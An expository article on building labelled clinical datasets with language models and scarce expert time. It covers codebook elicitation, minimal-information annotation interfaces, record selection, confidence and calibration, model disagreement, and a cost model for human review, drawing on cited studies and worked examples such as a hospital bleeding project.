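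- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 contested utterances without seeing the models' answers, and wrote a reason for every choice.

After the second and third exercises, a model revised the codebook using what the experts had written. The six models then applied every version of the codebook to 4,032 other utterances, which the experts had labelled during their six months of work. The accuracy figures below are for the six models' combined answers.

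| Codebook | Mean time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | none added | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none added | 53.1% |
| Expert-edited rules, other entries unchanged | 53 minutes | 52.0% |
| Expert-edited rules, other entries revised by a model | 53 minutes | 53.7% |
| Answers to questions, best of four versions | 179 minutes | 60.5% |
| Labels with reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
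| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

The two experts labelled 120 utterances between them in the last exercise. If they had spent that time correcting labels one by one, they would have fixed at most 120. Instead, the model turned their reasons into rules, which brought roughly 460 more of the 4,032 test labels into line with the experts'. The same rules could also improve the labels on thousands of other transcripts. The benefit was largest where the models had disagreed most, with F1 on the ten most contested labels rising from 0.30 to 0.57.

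Even with the best codebook, about a third of the labels were wrong. There were 30 labels to choose from. The experts accepted more than one label for about 6 per cent of the utterances, but the scoring counted only the first of these.

### Why approving drafts helped so little

The model that drafted the new rules could identify where the codebook was unclear, but it could not determine which answer the experts preferred, so its drafts were guesses. If three models label an utterance a hint and three label it a prompt to correct a mistake, a rule that favours either label will look reasonable. Before the experts edited the drafts, models that applied them were no more accurate than with the original codebook.

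Guesses of this kind are easy to approve. A person may agree with a well-written rule and notice that it is wrong only when it gives a bad answer on a real case. One expert spent 25.6 minutes on six labels, a little over four minutes each, and changed 223 words. The other spent 80.5 minutes and changed 1,293. The draft entries included example utterances, but nobody asked the experts to give their own answers before they read the model's version.

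Editing also seems to have been a poor way to draw out what the experts knew. In a survey afterwards, the two experts rated how well each exercise let them express their existing knowledge of the labels, on a scale of one to seven. Editing averaged 4, questions 5.5 and labelling with reasons 7. They also rated labelling lowest for mental effort, at an average of 3.5, compared with 5 for editing and 7 for the questions. Both gave the questions the highest possible rating for helping them notice distinctions they had not considered, so questions may be more useful early on, while a team is still working out what it wants. Ratings from two people are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the accuracy results.

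Models did not predict the experts' decisions well either. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues took 336 utterances on which the two experts had at first disagreed, gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, and had the two copies debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision 52 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but when the experts had to argue before they could agree on a definition, the text may contain little that a model could use to predict their decision.

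A few expert labels can supply what the drafts lacked. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, a model labelled ten biomedical abstracts, compared its answers with the experts', and identified the most common kind of disagreement. It then wrote a general rule with exceptions and added it to the guidelines. One such rule was to label each item in a list of conditions, as in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash". The researchers discarded any revision that didn't improve the score on the ten abstracts. They report that the process improved guidelines in tests on separate sets of 100 abstracts. This model did much the same job as the one that drafted rules for He and colleagues, but it had the experts' labels to check its answers against.

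### How far to trust the comparison

He et al. studied two experts working on one education project. Clinicians may find it harder than these experts did to put their knowledge into written reasons, or they may find it easier because medicine already has many formal definitions.

The three exercises differed in more than the form of the question. Editing took less than a third of the time of the other two, and it covered a different set of 12 labels, including the four on which the models disagreed most. The best question-answering version revised 25 codebook entries and the labelling version 24, while the experts edited only 12. The number of revised entries doesn't fully explain the difference in scores, because the versions that used answers to revise just 12 entries still scored between 55.2 and 58.0 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent for editing.

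The experts always did the editing first, then the questions, then the labelling, with a week or two between tasks. By the end, they had spent hours thinking about the boundaries between labels. One said that their understanding of the codes had grown as they worked and that the quality of their responses had changed. Labelling with reasons may have performed best partly because it came last.

He and colleagues present the method as a way to shorten months of codebook revision to days. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because both experts had already spent about 300 hours on the project before they began the exercises. It does show a good way to draw out knowledge that experts already have. A haematologist who has never thought about how to label a bleed in a discharge summary might not produce such useful reasons in three hours. Still, many clinicians have been making similar distinctions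 for years in their ordinary work, and asking them to label hard cases and explain their choices seems much more likely to work than sending them a draft to approve.

### When the expert has an hour a month

Many clinicians could not offer even three hours. In *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, Kothari, Vossler and colleagues worked with social workers at Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a safety-net hospital, which serves patients who have few other places to go. The hospital's 23 inpatient social workers together spend more than 300 hours a week reading charts to find out what patients need, such as housing, food or transport. The developers wanted a model to summarise this information, but the social workers could only meet them for one hour every few weeks and answer occasional emails.

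The developers' first attempts failed. They shadowed the social workers and wrote a prompt themselves, but still didn't understand the job well enough. They tried using old social work notes as reference summaries, but the notes recorded conversations with patients rather than what was in the chart. When they asked the social workers for general requirements, the answers were too vague to turn into a prompt. The social workers had no time to refine a prompt and could label only a few notes.

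The developers then split the summary into 15 separate items, such as housing and mental health, and worked on the definition of each in three stages:

1. They took terms and local services from the hospital's training documents for new social workers, and examples of wording from old notes.
2. They recruited clinicians and clinical researchers who knew some data science and had more time. These go-betweens labelled a small set of notes under the same instructions as the model, which exposed unclear definitions, and they settled as many as they could.
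3. They took what was left to the social workers, who reviewed the definitions and labelled a few notes that had defeated everyone else.

The social workers also corrected information in the training documents that had gone out of date.

To track progress, the developers used a second model to check whether each extraction was correct. It rated 77 per cent of extractions as correct with the first prompt, 88 per cent after the developers added the training documents, 91 per cent after advice from the go-betweens, and 95 per cent with examples from old notes. The largest improvement, from adding the training documents, required no expert time. None of the four versions isolates the effect of the social workers' own advice, so these figures don't measure how much their scarce time contributed.

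A model's approval is also weak evidence that a definition is the one users need. The judge model approved 92 per cent of extractions for "reason for consult", but human annotators agreed with only 65 per cent. Across all 15 items, the system matched the annotators 89 per cent of the time, the same rate at which they matched each other. Agreement between annotators was measured on about nine notes, and the annotators were developers and go-betweens, not social workers.

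The developers had planned an item on interpersonal violence, but only the social workers had the professional judgement to recognise it, and they had no time to validate the results. The team therefore broadened the item to "safety concerns", which everyone could label. The broader item was easier to check but less informative for a social worker who wants to know whether a patient's partner is violent. It might have been better to keep the narrow label and mark it as unchecked, as the application already did for some other items.

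This kind of preparation should help on most projects. *Thomson* (2026) recommends, in an appendix on working with experts, screening a draft guideline for common kinds of gap before any expert sees it, because many of the same weaknesses turn up in every field. A model can do much of that screening. In the bleeding project, it could flag that the guidelines never mention nosebleeds, and the haematologist could then spend the hour deciding whether to count them.

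### When a definition changes

People often revise a label's definition after they have started using it. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled research articles on prion disease, at first left "brain" unlabelled but later labelled it as an anatomical location. It also ignored "died" and "death" at first, then labelled them as complications. Each change made some of the earlier labels wrong.

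A serious objection to asking experts for definitions first is that an expert who has not yet seen the difficult cases is partly guessing, and if the definition later changes, somebody has to redo the early labels. On this view, the expert should start labelling and work out the definition along the way.

The objection is right that experts need to see real cases, which may be one reason labelling with reasons worked so well. But labels go out of date whether or not anyone has written down the definition. Without a written rule, the annotator's standard can shift unnoticed, and nobody will know which labels to revisit.

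Models have also made relabelling much cheaper. Goodman and colleagues paid $0.03 a note, and at that rate relabelling all 10,000 discharge summaries under a new rule would cost about $300. The reference labels are the expensive part, because people have to review them again.

The experts in He and colleagues' study never reopened a label once they had agreed on it, so some of the 4,032 test labels may reflect an understanding they had abandoned by July. A codebook that perfectly expressed their final view would score lower because of those utterances. Hein and colleagues instead updated their reference labels in every round, and Hein thinks a reference set should change with the research question. Updating keeps the labels current, but the people correcting the reference have just seen the model's answer and may move the reference towards it.

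When a labelling rule changes, a team can review only the old labels that the change might affect. If the hospital decides in the third month not to count brief nosebleeds, the team can run the model under the old and new rules and review the reference labels for notes where the two answers differ. It should also search the notes for "nosebleed" and the medical term "epistaxis", since the model may give the same wrong answer under both rules. If the annotators wrote a reason beside each label, the team can find the affected labels faster.

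It also helps to test the definitions on a small sample before building a large reference set. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a study of persuasive claims in business documents, treats definitions as open to revision and recommends a pilot round, with a structured review of disagreements, before a team commits to reference labels. For the bleeding project, a clinician could label 30 varied summaries and explain each choice. The team would turn the reasons into rules and try them on another 30. Clinicians would label the few hundred summaries for the final test only once new cases rarely led to changes in the rules.

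## Showing annotators only what a decision needs

Before a clinician labels those few hundred summaries, someone has to decide whether the screen will show, for example, the whole summary beside a list of every label, or one sentence and a yes-or-no question. The principle of minimum required information is that annotators should see, and have to do, only what the next decision needs. It covers four changes.

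| What the team reduces | Example from the bleeding project |
|---|---|
| Labels in view | Ask about nosebleeds in every summary before moving to the next label |
| Difficulty of the question | Ask whether the patient bled, and let software calculate the fall in haemoglobin |
| Text | Show the paragraph that mentions melaena, not all six pages |
| Mechanical work | Let the annotator click roughly on "melaena" while software finds the edges of the word |

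Cutting the text is the riskiest of these changes, because it can remove the evidence for the right answer. The others leave the note intact.

Minimum required information has a similar name to a principle in privacy law, such as the American health privacy rule that limits many disclosures of patient data to the "minimum necessary". The privacy principle governs what a person may see, whereas minimum required information is about what helps them decide. A haematologist who is allowed to open the chart may still work better from one paragraph, and a contractor who needs the whole chart to answer correctly doesn't thereby gain permission to read it. Removing names and addresses from a six-page note protects the patient but hardly shortens the reading.

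### One label at a time

Annotators usually apply all the labels to one text before opening the next. In Explosion's guide to annotation workflows, which accompanies a talk from February 2026, Montani recommends applying one label to all the texts before starting the next label. With 12 labels and 200 texts, both orders need 2,400 decisions. But working text by text means recalling a different definition, with all its exceptions, for every decision, while working label by label means doing so only 12 times, which puts much less strain on working memory.

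The guide treats the two orders as equally long. That is true of the decisions but not of the reading, because labels-first ordering means opening each text 12 times. If r is the time needed to read a text and d the time needed to recall a definition, the work apart from the decisions themselves is:

- texts first: 200r + 2,400d
- labels first: 2,400r + 12d

Labels-first is quicker when 2,200r is less than 2,388d, or roughly when reading a text takes less time than recalling a definition. This model is crude because people reread a familiar text faster, which favours labels-first, and can dismiss many labels at a glance, which favours the usual order.

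Reporters at S&P Global Commodity Insights, which publishes commodity prices, write very brief notes of trades they hear about, each with up to 32 attributes such as price, buyer and location. Christopher Ewen, a product manager, was at first the only expert available to label the notes. Marking every attribute in each note was too slow, so the team switched to marking one attribute at a time. Explosion reports that this made annotation more than ten times faster.

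The claim comes from Explosion's case study of one annotator using a tool that Explosion sells. There was no controlled comparison, and Explosion does not give timings for the old method or compare the accuracy of the labels under the two orders. Ewen had presumably also had some practice by the time of the switch.

Ewen eventually needed about 30 minutes per attribute for each market. The carbon credits market had 1,809 training and evaluation examples, so if every example went through every pass, Ewen spent about one second on each example per pass. The order of work helped, but this pace was possible because, after the first hundred or so examples, a model filled in the labels and Ewen mostly pressed a key to accept them.

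Labels-first ordering can also create the kind of repetitive work that people do badly. If four of the 200 texts mention a nosebleed, the annotator answers "no" 196 times. But later passes can be shorter, because annotators can skip the question about the site of a bleed for patients who didn't have one.

### Simpler questions and fewer clicks

Montani's guide describes a developer who wanted to remove children's names from legal documents and created a label for "name of a minor". Often the only sign of a person's age in the text was a date of birth, and the correct label would change as people grew up. The guide recommends labelling names and dates of birth, then calculating who is a minor.

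The same approach works for the fall in haemoglobin that can qualify a bleed as major. If software can read the laboratory data, it can find the two results and subtract one from the other, so the clinician can concentrate on whether the patient was bleeding. If the team later changes the time limit for the fall from 30 days to seven, it can rerun the calculation without asking anyone to relabel a note.

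Links between facts are awkward to label because the annotator has to connect words that may be pages apart. In another of Explosion's examples, a language model writes possible statements about which company bought which, and the annotator ticks the true ones. A clinical statement might be "The patient was taking warfarin when the bleed began." Ticking a statement is much easier than drawing a line from a drug to an event, but the annotator can tick only the statements the model wrote. If the model omits a second anticoagulant, the annotator may never record it.

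More answer options can make a question easier. *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, 2019), a doctoral thesis on document review, cites a finding that professional assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) preferred three levels of relevance to a yes or no because the decision was easier. A "probable" option could similarly spare annotators from having to label "likely GI bleed" as a yes or no.

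There are fewer objections to automating mechanical steps. Explosion's annotation tool extends a rough selection to the nearest word boundaries, so annotators don't have to select "melaena" exactly from first letter to last. This depends on the software dividing the text into words sensibly. S&P Global's team needed custom rules for unusual punctuation, and clinical shorthand may need them too. If the software treats "Hb112->71" as one word, an annotator can't mark the 71 alone.

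Hiding unlikely labels can save annotators time, but it can also slow them down. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface*, Desmond and colleagues (2021) tested an assistant that predicted the most probable labels for each example in a task with many labels. The interface showed a short list and hid the remaining labels behind a "view more" button. Explosion reports that people were significantly more accurate with the assistance and chose the model's top suggestion only when it applied. But people who had to open the hidden labels were generally slower than those who had no assistance. The interface also sorted labels by the model's confidence instead of alphabetically, so people could not rely on remembering where each one was.

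Some of that delay probably came from the texts themselves, since a text may be difficult for a person too if a model leaves the right label off its short list. The model predates today's language models, which would probably omit the right label less often.

Suppose a short list of labels saves two seconds when it contains the right label and adds seven when it doesn't. It saves time overall only if it contains the right label in more than seven cases out of nine. Keeping the labels in a fixed order avoids part of the delay, however accurate the model is.

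### What happens with long notes

A discharge summary takes much longer to read than a note about an oil trade. If reading takes two minutes, 200 summaries take 6.7 hours to read once and 80 hours to read 12 times. Labels-first ordering, which requires the repeated reading, would then save time only if recalling a definition took nearly two minutes, which would suggest a problem with the definition.

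The order becomes practical again if software first finds the relevant passage for each label. Reading all twelve passages must take less time than one full reading, which allows ten seconds for each, enough for two or three sentences. If the software can't find such passages reliably, reading each summary once and answering related labels together makes more sense.

Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, showed how much text a coding model can do without. They worked with discharge summaries from a Boston hospital and built the short version in stages:

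1. One model marked every mention of a disorder, finding, procedure, medication or relevant circumstance, such as an allergy.
2. A second model judged whether each mention was present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about somebody else.
3. Software deleted normal findings and anything absent or hypothetical.
4. It put the remaining mentions in their original order under the original headings.

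The median summary shrank from 1,627 words to 353, and the collection as a whole to 22 per cent of its original length. (At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1,627 words take nearly seven minutes, so anyone who finishes in two is skimming.)

Douglas and colleagues then trained the same type of coding model on each version. F1 across all code assignments was 59.6 with the full text and 58.8 with the short version. When rare codes counted as much as common ones, F1 was 26.1 with the full text and 24.8 with the short version. Shuffling the mentions lowered the first score by a further 1.5 points and the second by 3.0, so even this model made some use of their order.

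This result is about models and doesn't show how well a person would code from the same 353 words. The full-text model was far from perfect and may have ignored context that a professional coder would have used. Removing that context would barely affect the model's score but could matter a great deal to the coder.

The filter was also designed for assigning codes, which describe what a patient has. In the bleeding project, it would delete "CT head: no intracranial haemorrhage". A clinician who saw only the filtered text could not tell whether a scan had ruled out a bleed or nobody had looked for one. Douglas and colleagues warn that mistakes in finding the mentions could remove needed context.

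### Passages and full records with human readers

Zhang compared excerpts with full documents, using newspaper articles rather than clinical text. Fifty participants, most of them from science and engineering, had an hour per task to find as many articles as they could on a given topic. A model repeatedly chose the most promising paragraph in the collection. In one version, participants judged the article from only its title, date and that paragraph. In another, they could also open the full article. Some tasks included a search engine, but the clearest comparison is between the tasks without one.

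Participants found an average of 42.3 articles that NIST's assessors had also marked relevant when they saw only paragraphs, and 26.5 when they could also open the full article. With paragraphs alone, 45 per cent of their choices were correct, compared with 50 per cent when the full article was available. This may be because they worked faster and reached harder articles. When Zhang compared equal numbers of choices on each topic, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared.

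The advantage may not carry over to clinical labels. Zhang told participants that an article was relevant if any part of it was, so one relevant paragraph was enough to decide. A negative clinical label often depends on the whole record. Misjudging one article also mattered little because there were always more to find, whereas a hospital counting bleeds needs the right answer for each patient.

Studies have reduced the record for clinical reviewers in several ways. In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues (2023) replaced the chart with selected diagnosis codes, test results and drugs, arranged in the order of a clinician's reasoning. In *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool*, Noori, Magdamo and colleagues (2022) kept the notes but ranked them and highlighted phrases about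 memory and daily living. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) showed a model's proposed values with supporting quotations, each linked to the full note. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered 19 questions about a patient's heart failure with or without a model's summary beside the record.

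| Study | What reviewers saw | Time, compared with the ordinary record |
|---|---|---|
| Ostropolets and colleagues | Selected codes, results and drugs | 30 minutes for 20 patients, against 67 |
| Noori and colleagues | Ranked and highlighted notes | Median 2.2 times faster |
| Neuse and colleagues | Proposed values with quotations | Median 3.6 minutes a patient, against 9.4 |
| *Verifiable Summarization* | Summary beside the record | Mean 9.45 minutes a patient, against 10.30 |

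The small difference in the last study could easily be due to chance. Only eight physicians took part, each reviewing the same eight patients, so the study could have missed a moderate saving. Still, a summary may save little if readers go back to the record to check it.

In the study by Ostropolets and colleagues, four clinicians were about equally accurate with the reduced view (88 per cent) and the full chart (87 per cent), but they made different mistakes with each. With the reduced view, reviewers rejected a true case of appendicitis because the pathology report was missing and they assumed it would have been negative. With the full chart, they overlooked a cancer of the appendix, and elsewhere they missed diabetes and asthma in patients' early records. This evidence was in the charts but hard to find, so giving reviewers a full chart does not ensure that they see everything in it.

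These averages also hide differences between conditions. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which reviewers had to distinguish from asthma, accuracy was 80 per cent with the reduced view and 85 per cent with the chart. There were only 20 patients for each condition, so this difference may be due to chance, but a history of asthma often turns up in old notes.

Pairs of reviewers agreed on 91 per cent of patients when they used the reduced view, compared with 76 per cent without it. Noori and colleagues also found higher agreement with their tool, with a kappa of 0.89 compared with 0.80 for ordinary chart review. Higher agreement may not mean better labels, because two people who see the same selection will tend to agree even when it misleads them both.

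Labels made with Noori and colleagues' tool agreed only moderately with those from ordinary review, with a mean kappa of 0.67. Where they differed, ordinary reviewers had labelled the patient impaired and the tool's users had chosen normal. The researchers looked at these cases and concluded that the tool had drawn attention to reassuring passages that ordinary reviewers easily missed. That may be right, but the way the team converted the ordinary labels could also explain some of the one-sided disagreement. Those labels came from an earlier study with five grades, and the team had counted everyone below "normal" as impaired, including people on the borderline.

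Neuse and colleagues found the largest gain in accuracy, from 68 per cent with manual review to 89 per cent with the model's help. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed 20 patients, half manually and half with the model. The patients had a median of more than 250 notes each, and the model helped most with facts scattered across several notes. The reviewers saw the model's answers as well as quotations from the notes, so the study can't separate the benefit of finding the right passage from that of seeing a proposed answer. Another limitation is that the reference labels came from a single clinician.

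A more serious weakness of their interface was that the reviewer saw nothing to correct if the model missed a value. In an earlier test on 12 items, the model had found no values for three of them, including family history of cancer, although the reference labels contained some. A reviewer could approve every item on the screen and still leave such gaps in the database.

### When the decisive sentence is somewhere else

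Suppose a clinician has to decide whether a patient bled while taking an anticoagulant, and software shows them only this invented passage from a six-page summary: "74M, AF, on apixaban. Admitted 20 May with melaena, Hb 71, 2 units given." From this passage, the answer looks like yes. But on page five, a social worker wrote, "Hasn't collected any tablets since early March." The patient had probably run out of apixaban weeks before the bleed, so the right label is probably no.

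A search for words about bleeding or anticoagulants would miss the social worker's sentence, because it contains neither. A language model that reads all six pages has a better chance of finding it, particularly if the team asks for evidence both for and against the label. But the model may miss it too, and the clinician couldn't tell from the passage on the screen.

Other gaps are easier to notice. If the passage were "Melaena on usual blood thinner, see clinic letter", the clinician would know to look further. A link to the full note lets them do this, and it should open at the relevant passage, as in Neuse and colleagues' interface. Using the link will take some time, as Zhang's experiment suggests. A team can record how often annotators use it. If annotators open the note for most decisions about one label, the passages for that label are too short.

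The clinician also needs an "insufficient context" option, so that they don't have to guess when a fact is missing. *Overview of the BioCreative VI text-mining services for Kinome Curation Track* describes a similar option in a competition to extract facts about proteins from research papers. The organisers planned to have curators grade excerpts of up to 500 characters as sufficient, irrelevant, or promising but requiring the full paper. No team entered that part of the competition, so the scale was not tested.

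A clinician who answers "insufficient context" should then see the full note, and that answer should never count as "no". Clinicians also need a separate answer for records that leave the question open even when read in full. Noori and colleagues' reviewers marked 111 of 527 patients as "undetermined" for this reason.

Neither the link nor the extra answer would help with the patient who stopped collecting tablets, because the clinician has no reason to use them. Someone has to read a random sample of notes in full to find errors like that, without seeing the answers from the passages. The sample should include notes in which the software found no passage, since otherwise nobody would look at them. When the answers from the full note and the passage differ, the team should check whether the decisive sentence was missing from the passage. If the passage included it, the first reader overlooked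 or misjudged it, and a longer passage might not have helped.

Some labels need these precautions less than others. In *Automated Travel History Extraction From Clinical Notes*, annotators marked places in short snippets and recorded whether the patient had been there. The sentence that names a place often shows whether the patient went. Snippets are much less suitable for labels that depend on timing or on something being absent from the whole record. Even for travel, two annotators who agree about a snippet can't tell whether another page contradicts it.

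A single label that needs the full note can eliminate the time saved by showing annotators only passages for the other labels. Once a clinician has spent 6.7 hours reading 200 summaries to establish who was taking an anticoagulant, they may as well assign the other 11 labels during the same reading. Saving time therefore depends on reading fewer summaries in full.

In the bleeding project, the team could first ask only whether each patient bled, and show a passage chosen for that question. At ten seconds each, 200 passages take 33 minutes. If 40 patients bled, a clinician can read their summaries in full in 80 minutes and label the anticoagulant, the site and everything else. The clinician would also have a fair chance of noticing the uncollected tablets. Reading 30 of the other 160 summaries in full adds an hour and gives a first indication of whether the passages are missing bleeds. The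 total is just under three hours.

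## Choosing which records an expert sees

At just under three hours for every 200 summaries, a clinician would need about 144 hours to get through all 10,000. The hospital probably can't spare that, so the team has to choose which records the clinician sees. It can choose at three different times.

| Method | When the team chooses | What the expert's labels are for |
|---|---|---|
| Selective annotation | Before setting up the model | Examples for the prompt, or tests of the guidelines |
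| Active learning | Repeatedly, while training or improving the model | The next version of the model or prompt |
| Routing | After the model has answered | Correcting those particular answers |

Gaspar and colleagues used clustering to find promising summaries, which is an example of selective annotation. In active learning, a team trains a model on a few labels, asks an expert to label the records the model is least sure about, and trains the model again. CliniCoCo, a system for diagnosis coding, also selects records in batches. In routing, the team accepts some of the model's answers and sends the others to a person, without changing the model.

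A record can be worth an expert's time for one of these purposes but not another. If the model mishandles the phrase "likely GI bleed" in 300 summaries, one or two labelled examples may be enough to improve the prompt, but routing could send all 300 to the clinician.

Whichever method the team uses, the chosen records won't be typical. A model that scores 70 per cent on the 200 hardest summaries may score 95 per cent on the whole collection, so the team needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

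### Covering the rare labels

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 summaries describe a bleed into a joint. A random sample of 200 has about a two in three chance of containing none of them. The team would then have no example for the prompt and no way to test its definition.

To cover rare labels, the team divides the collection into rough groups, using search terms, billing codes or software that clusters similar texts, and takes a few records from each. It can also keep a list of the labels and difficult distinctions the sample still lacks, and add the record that covers the most of them, which is roughly how He and colleagues chose contested utterances for their experts.

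This works before there is a model, but somebody has to know what to look for. A haematologist could list the unusual sites of bleeding in a few minutes, which may be a better use of their time than labelling another 20 ordinary stomach bleeds.

### Model confidence

StructEase, a system from 2024, combines coverage with the model's confidence. Karayanni, Awwad and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Experts in the Loop*, tested it on a collection of 17,888 emergency-department notes about injuries involving small vehicles such as electric scooters. The model, GPT-4o mini, had to decide whether the patient had worn a helmet, had not worn one, or whether the note left it unclear. Each round had four steps:

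1. The model labelled a random tenth of the notes.
2. Software calculated a confidence score for each label.
3. An expert labelled the ten least confident notes in each of the three predicted classes, 30 in all.
4. A language model rewrote the prompt, using the notes that the first model had got wrong as examples.

Two physicians had labelled 2,000 notes for scoring. F1 was 0.935 with the first prompt. After one round it reached a median of 0.974 over six runs, compared with 0.959 when the expert labelled randomly chosen notes. Labelling random notes therefore achieved more than half of the improvement, and the advantage of careful selection was only just statistically significant (P = 0.044). A second round raised F1 to 0.986. The task was fairly easy, and careful selection might matter more with 30 labels than with three labels.

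Taking ten notes from each class stops the most common class from filling the batch. But the classes are the model's predictions, so if the model confidently labels a "no helmet" note as "helmet", the expert is unlikely to see it.

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer:

confidence = exp[(1/n) × Σ log Pᵢ]

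Here n is the number of tokens and Pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is the cube root of 0.684, or 0.88.

An average like this can hide the model's uncertainty about the word that matters. If an answer has 20 tokens, and the model gave 19 of them a probability close to one but the decisive "no" a probability of 0.55, the score is still 0.97. Using the probability of the decisive word alone avoids this, but it can also mislead if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model reaches that word.

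Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. Some were graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of these science questions, and 48 per cent of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and 36 per cent of its consistent answers were wrong.

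Most clinical notes are much easier than these questions, and newer models get most of the questions right, so the error rate in a labelling project should be well below 48 per cent. But the underlying problem also applies to ordinary notes. If a model takes "consistent with cancer" to express doubt, it will probably do so all 50 times.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.90 are correct. To check this, a team groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average score with its accuracy. Suppose a clinician has labelled 1,000 randomly chosen records:

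| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.09. A team that trusted the scores would expect 80 errors among the 800 confident answers, but there are 160.

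The remedy is to replace the scores with the observed error rates, so that an answer in the first group is given a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. This corrects the estimated risk but leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 will still be among the last that anyone reviews.

### Disagreement between models

A team can also have several models label the same record and measure how far they disagree. He and colleagues used normalised vote entropy for this:

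D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

Here p is the share of the models that chose each label, and n is the number of models. Suppose six models read a summary. Three label it "severe bleeding", two "clinically significant bleeding" and one "history of bleeding". The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the calculation goes like this:

- 1/2 contributes 0.500, 1/3 contributes 0.528 and 1/6 contributes 0.431, which add up to 1.459.
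- log₂ 6 is 2.585.
- D is 1.459 ÷ 2.585, or about 0.56.

The score is zero when all the models agree and one when they all give different labels. On a yes-or-no question, the highest score six models can reach is 0.39, when they split three against three. A team that reviewed only records scoring above 0.5 would never review a yes-or-no label, so it needs a separate cut-off for each type of question. The formula also ignores how serious a disagreement is. A split between "severe bleeding" and "no bleeding" scores the same as a split between "severe" and "clinically significant".

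Disagreement between models helps to find mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' majority answer was correct for 91 per cent of the pairs on which all nine agreed, but for only 63 per cent of the rest.

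The models gave different labels to 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Someone who reviewed all of those would see about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have to read about two-thirds of the collection. The sample deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so a reviewer should have less to read with more ordinary text.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided careful human coders, and that clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement in both groups. If the six models keep disagreeing about nosebleeds, the team should probably ask the clinician about the definition first.

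### When a review is worth its cost

If a label has probability p of being wrong and an error costs the hospital L, accepting the label without review costs pL on average.

A review costs c, and the label may still be wrong afterwards. If the reviewer fixes a wrong label with probability h, there is a chance of p(1 − h) that the model was wrong and the reviewer didn't correct it. If the reviewer spoils a right label with probability d, there is a chance of (1 − p)d that a correct answer becomes wrong. The average cost with review is therefore c + L[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)d]. Review pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

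L[ph − (1 − p)d] > c

Rearranging gives the probability of error above which the team should ask for a review:

p > (c/L + d) ÷ (h + d)

Suppose an error costs $40 and a review costs $4, and the reviewer fixes 80 per cent of wrong labels and spoils 2 per cent of right ones. The threshold is (0.10 + 0.02) ÷ 0.82, or about 0.15. The team should accept a label with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and review one with a 20 per cent chance.

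The threshold depends heavily on the reviewer. The figures for the second and third reviewers below are invented, but they show how it moves.

| Reviewer | Fixes wrong labels (h) | Spoils right labels (d) | Review pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Tired | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Deferential | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Tired reviewers miss more errors and introduce more. Deferential reviewers usually accept the model's label, so they introduce few errors but also fix few. If a reviewer fixes fewer than one wrong label in ten, a $4 review saves less than $4 on average even when the label is certainly wrong, so it isn't worth buying.

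Review can make labels worse even when its cost, c, is zero. The careful reviewer's threshold is then 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.024. If the model is right more than about 97.6 per cent of the time, this reviewer will spoil more labels than they fix.

The threshold also depends on the reviewer's price. The research assistants in Goodman and colleagues' study cost about $0.70 a note, which would lower the threshold to about 0.05 if they were as good as the careful reviewer. An oncologist costs nearly $390 a note, which is never worth paying to prevent a $40 error. That is a reason to have a cheaper reader look first and pass on only what they can't settle. The team can then apply the same rule again, using the chance that the cheaper reader is wrong.

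A single value of L also assumes that all errors are equally bad. For an answer of "no bleed", the team can use one cost for a missed bleed and another for a false one:

L(missed) × ph − L(false) × (1 − p)d > c

Suppose one "no" in 100 hides a bleed. If a missed bleed and a false alarm each cost $40, expert review does more harm than good, even before counting its price. If a missed bleed instead costs $1,000, because the hospital is looking for a dangerous drug interaction, review saves an average of $8.00 per record by catching bleeds and loses $0.79 through false alarms. The net benefit is about $7.20, so a $4 review is worth paying for.

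The team can measure h and d by mixing records with known labels into the reviewer's work and changing the model's answer to a wrong one in some of them. Fifty wrong answers would give a rough value for h. Estimating d takes more records, because a reviewer who spoils 2 per cent of right answers would spoil only about one in a sample of 50.

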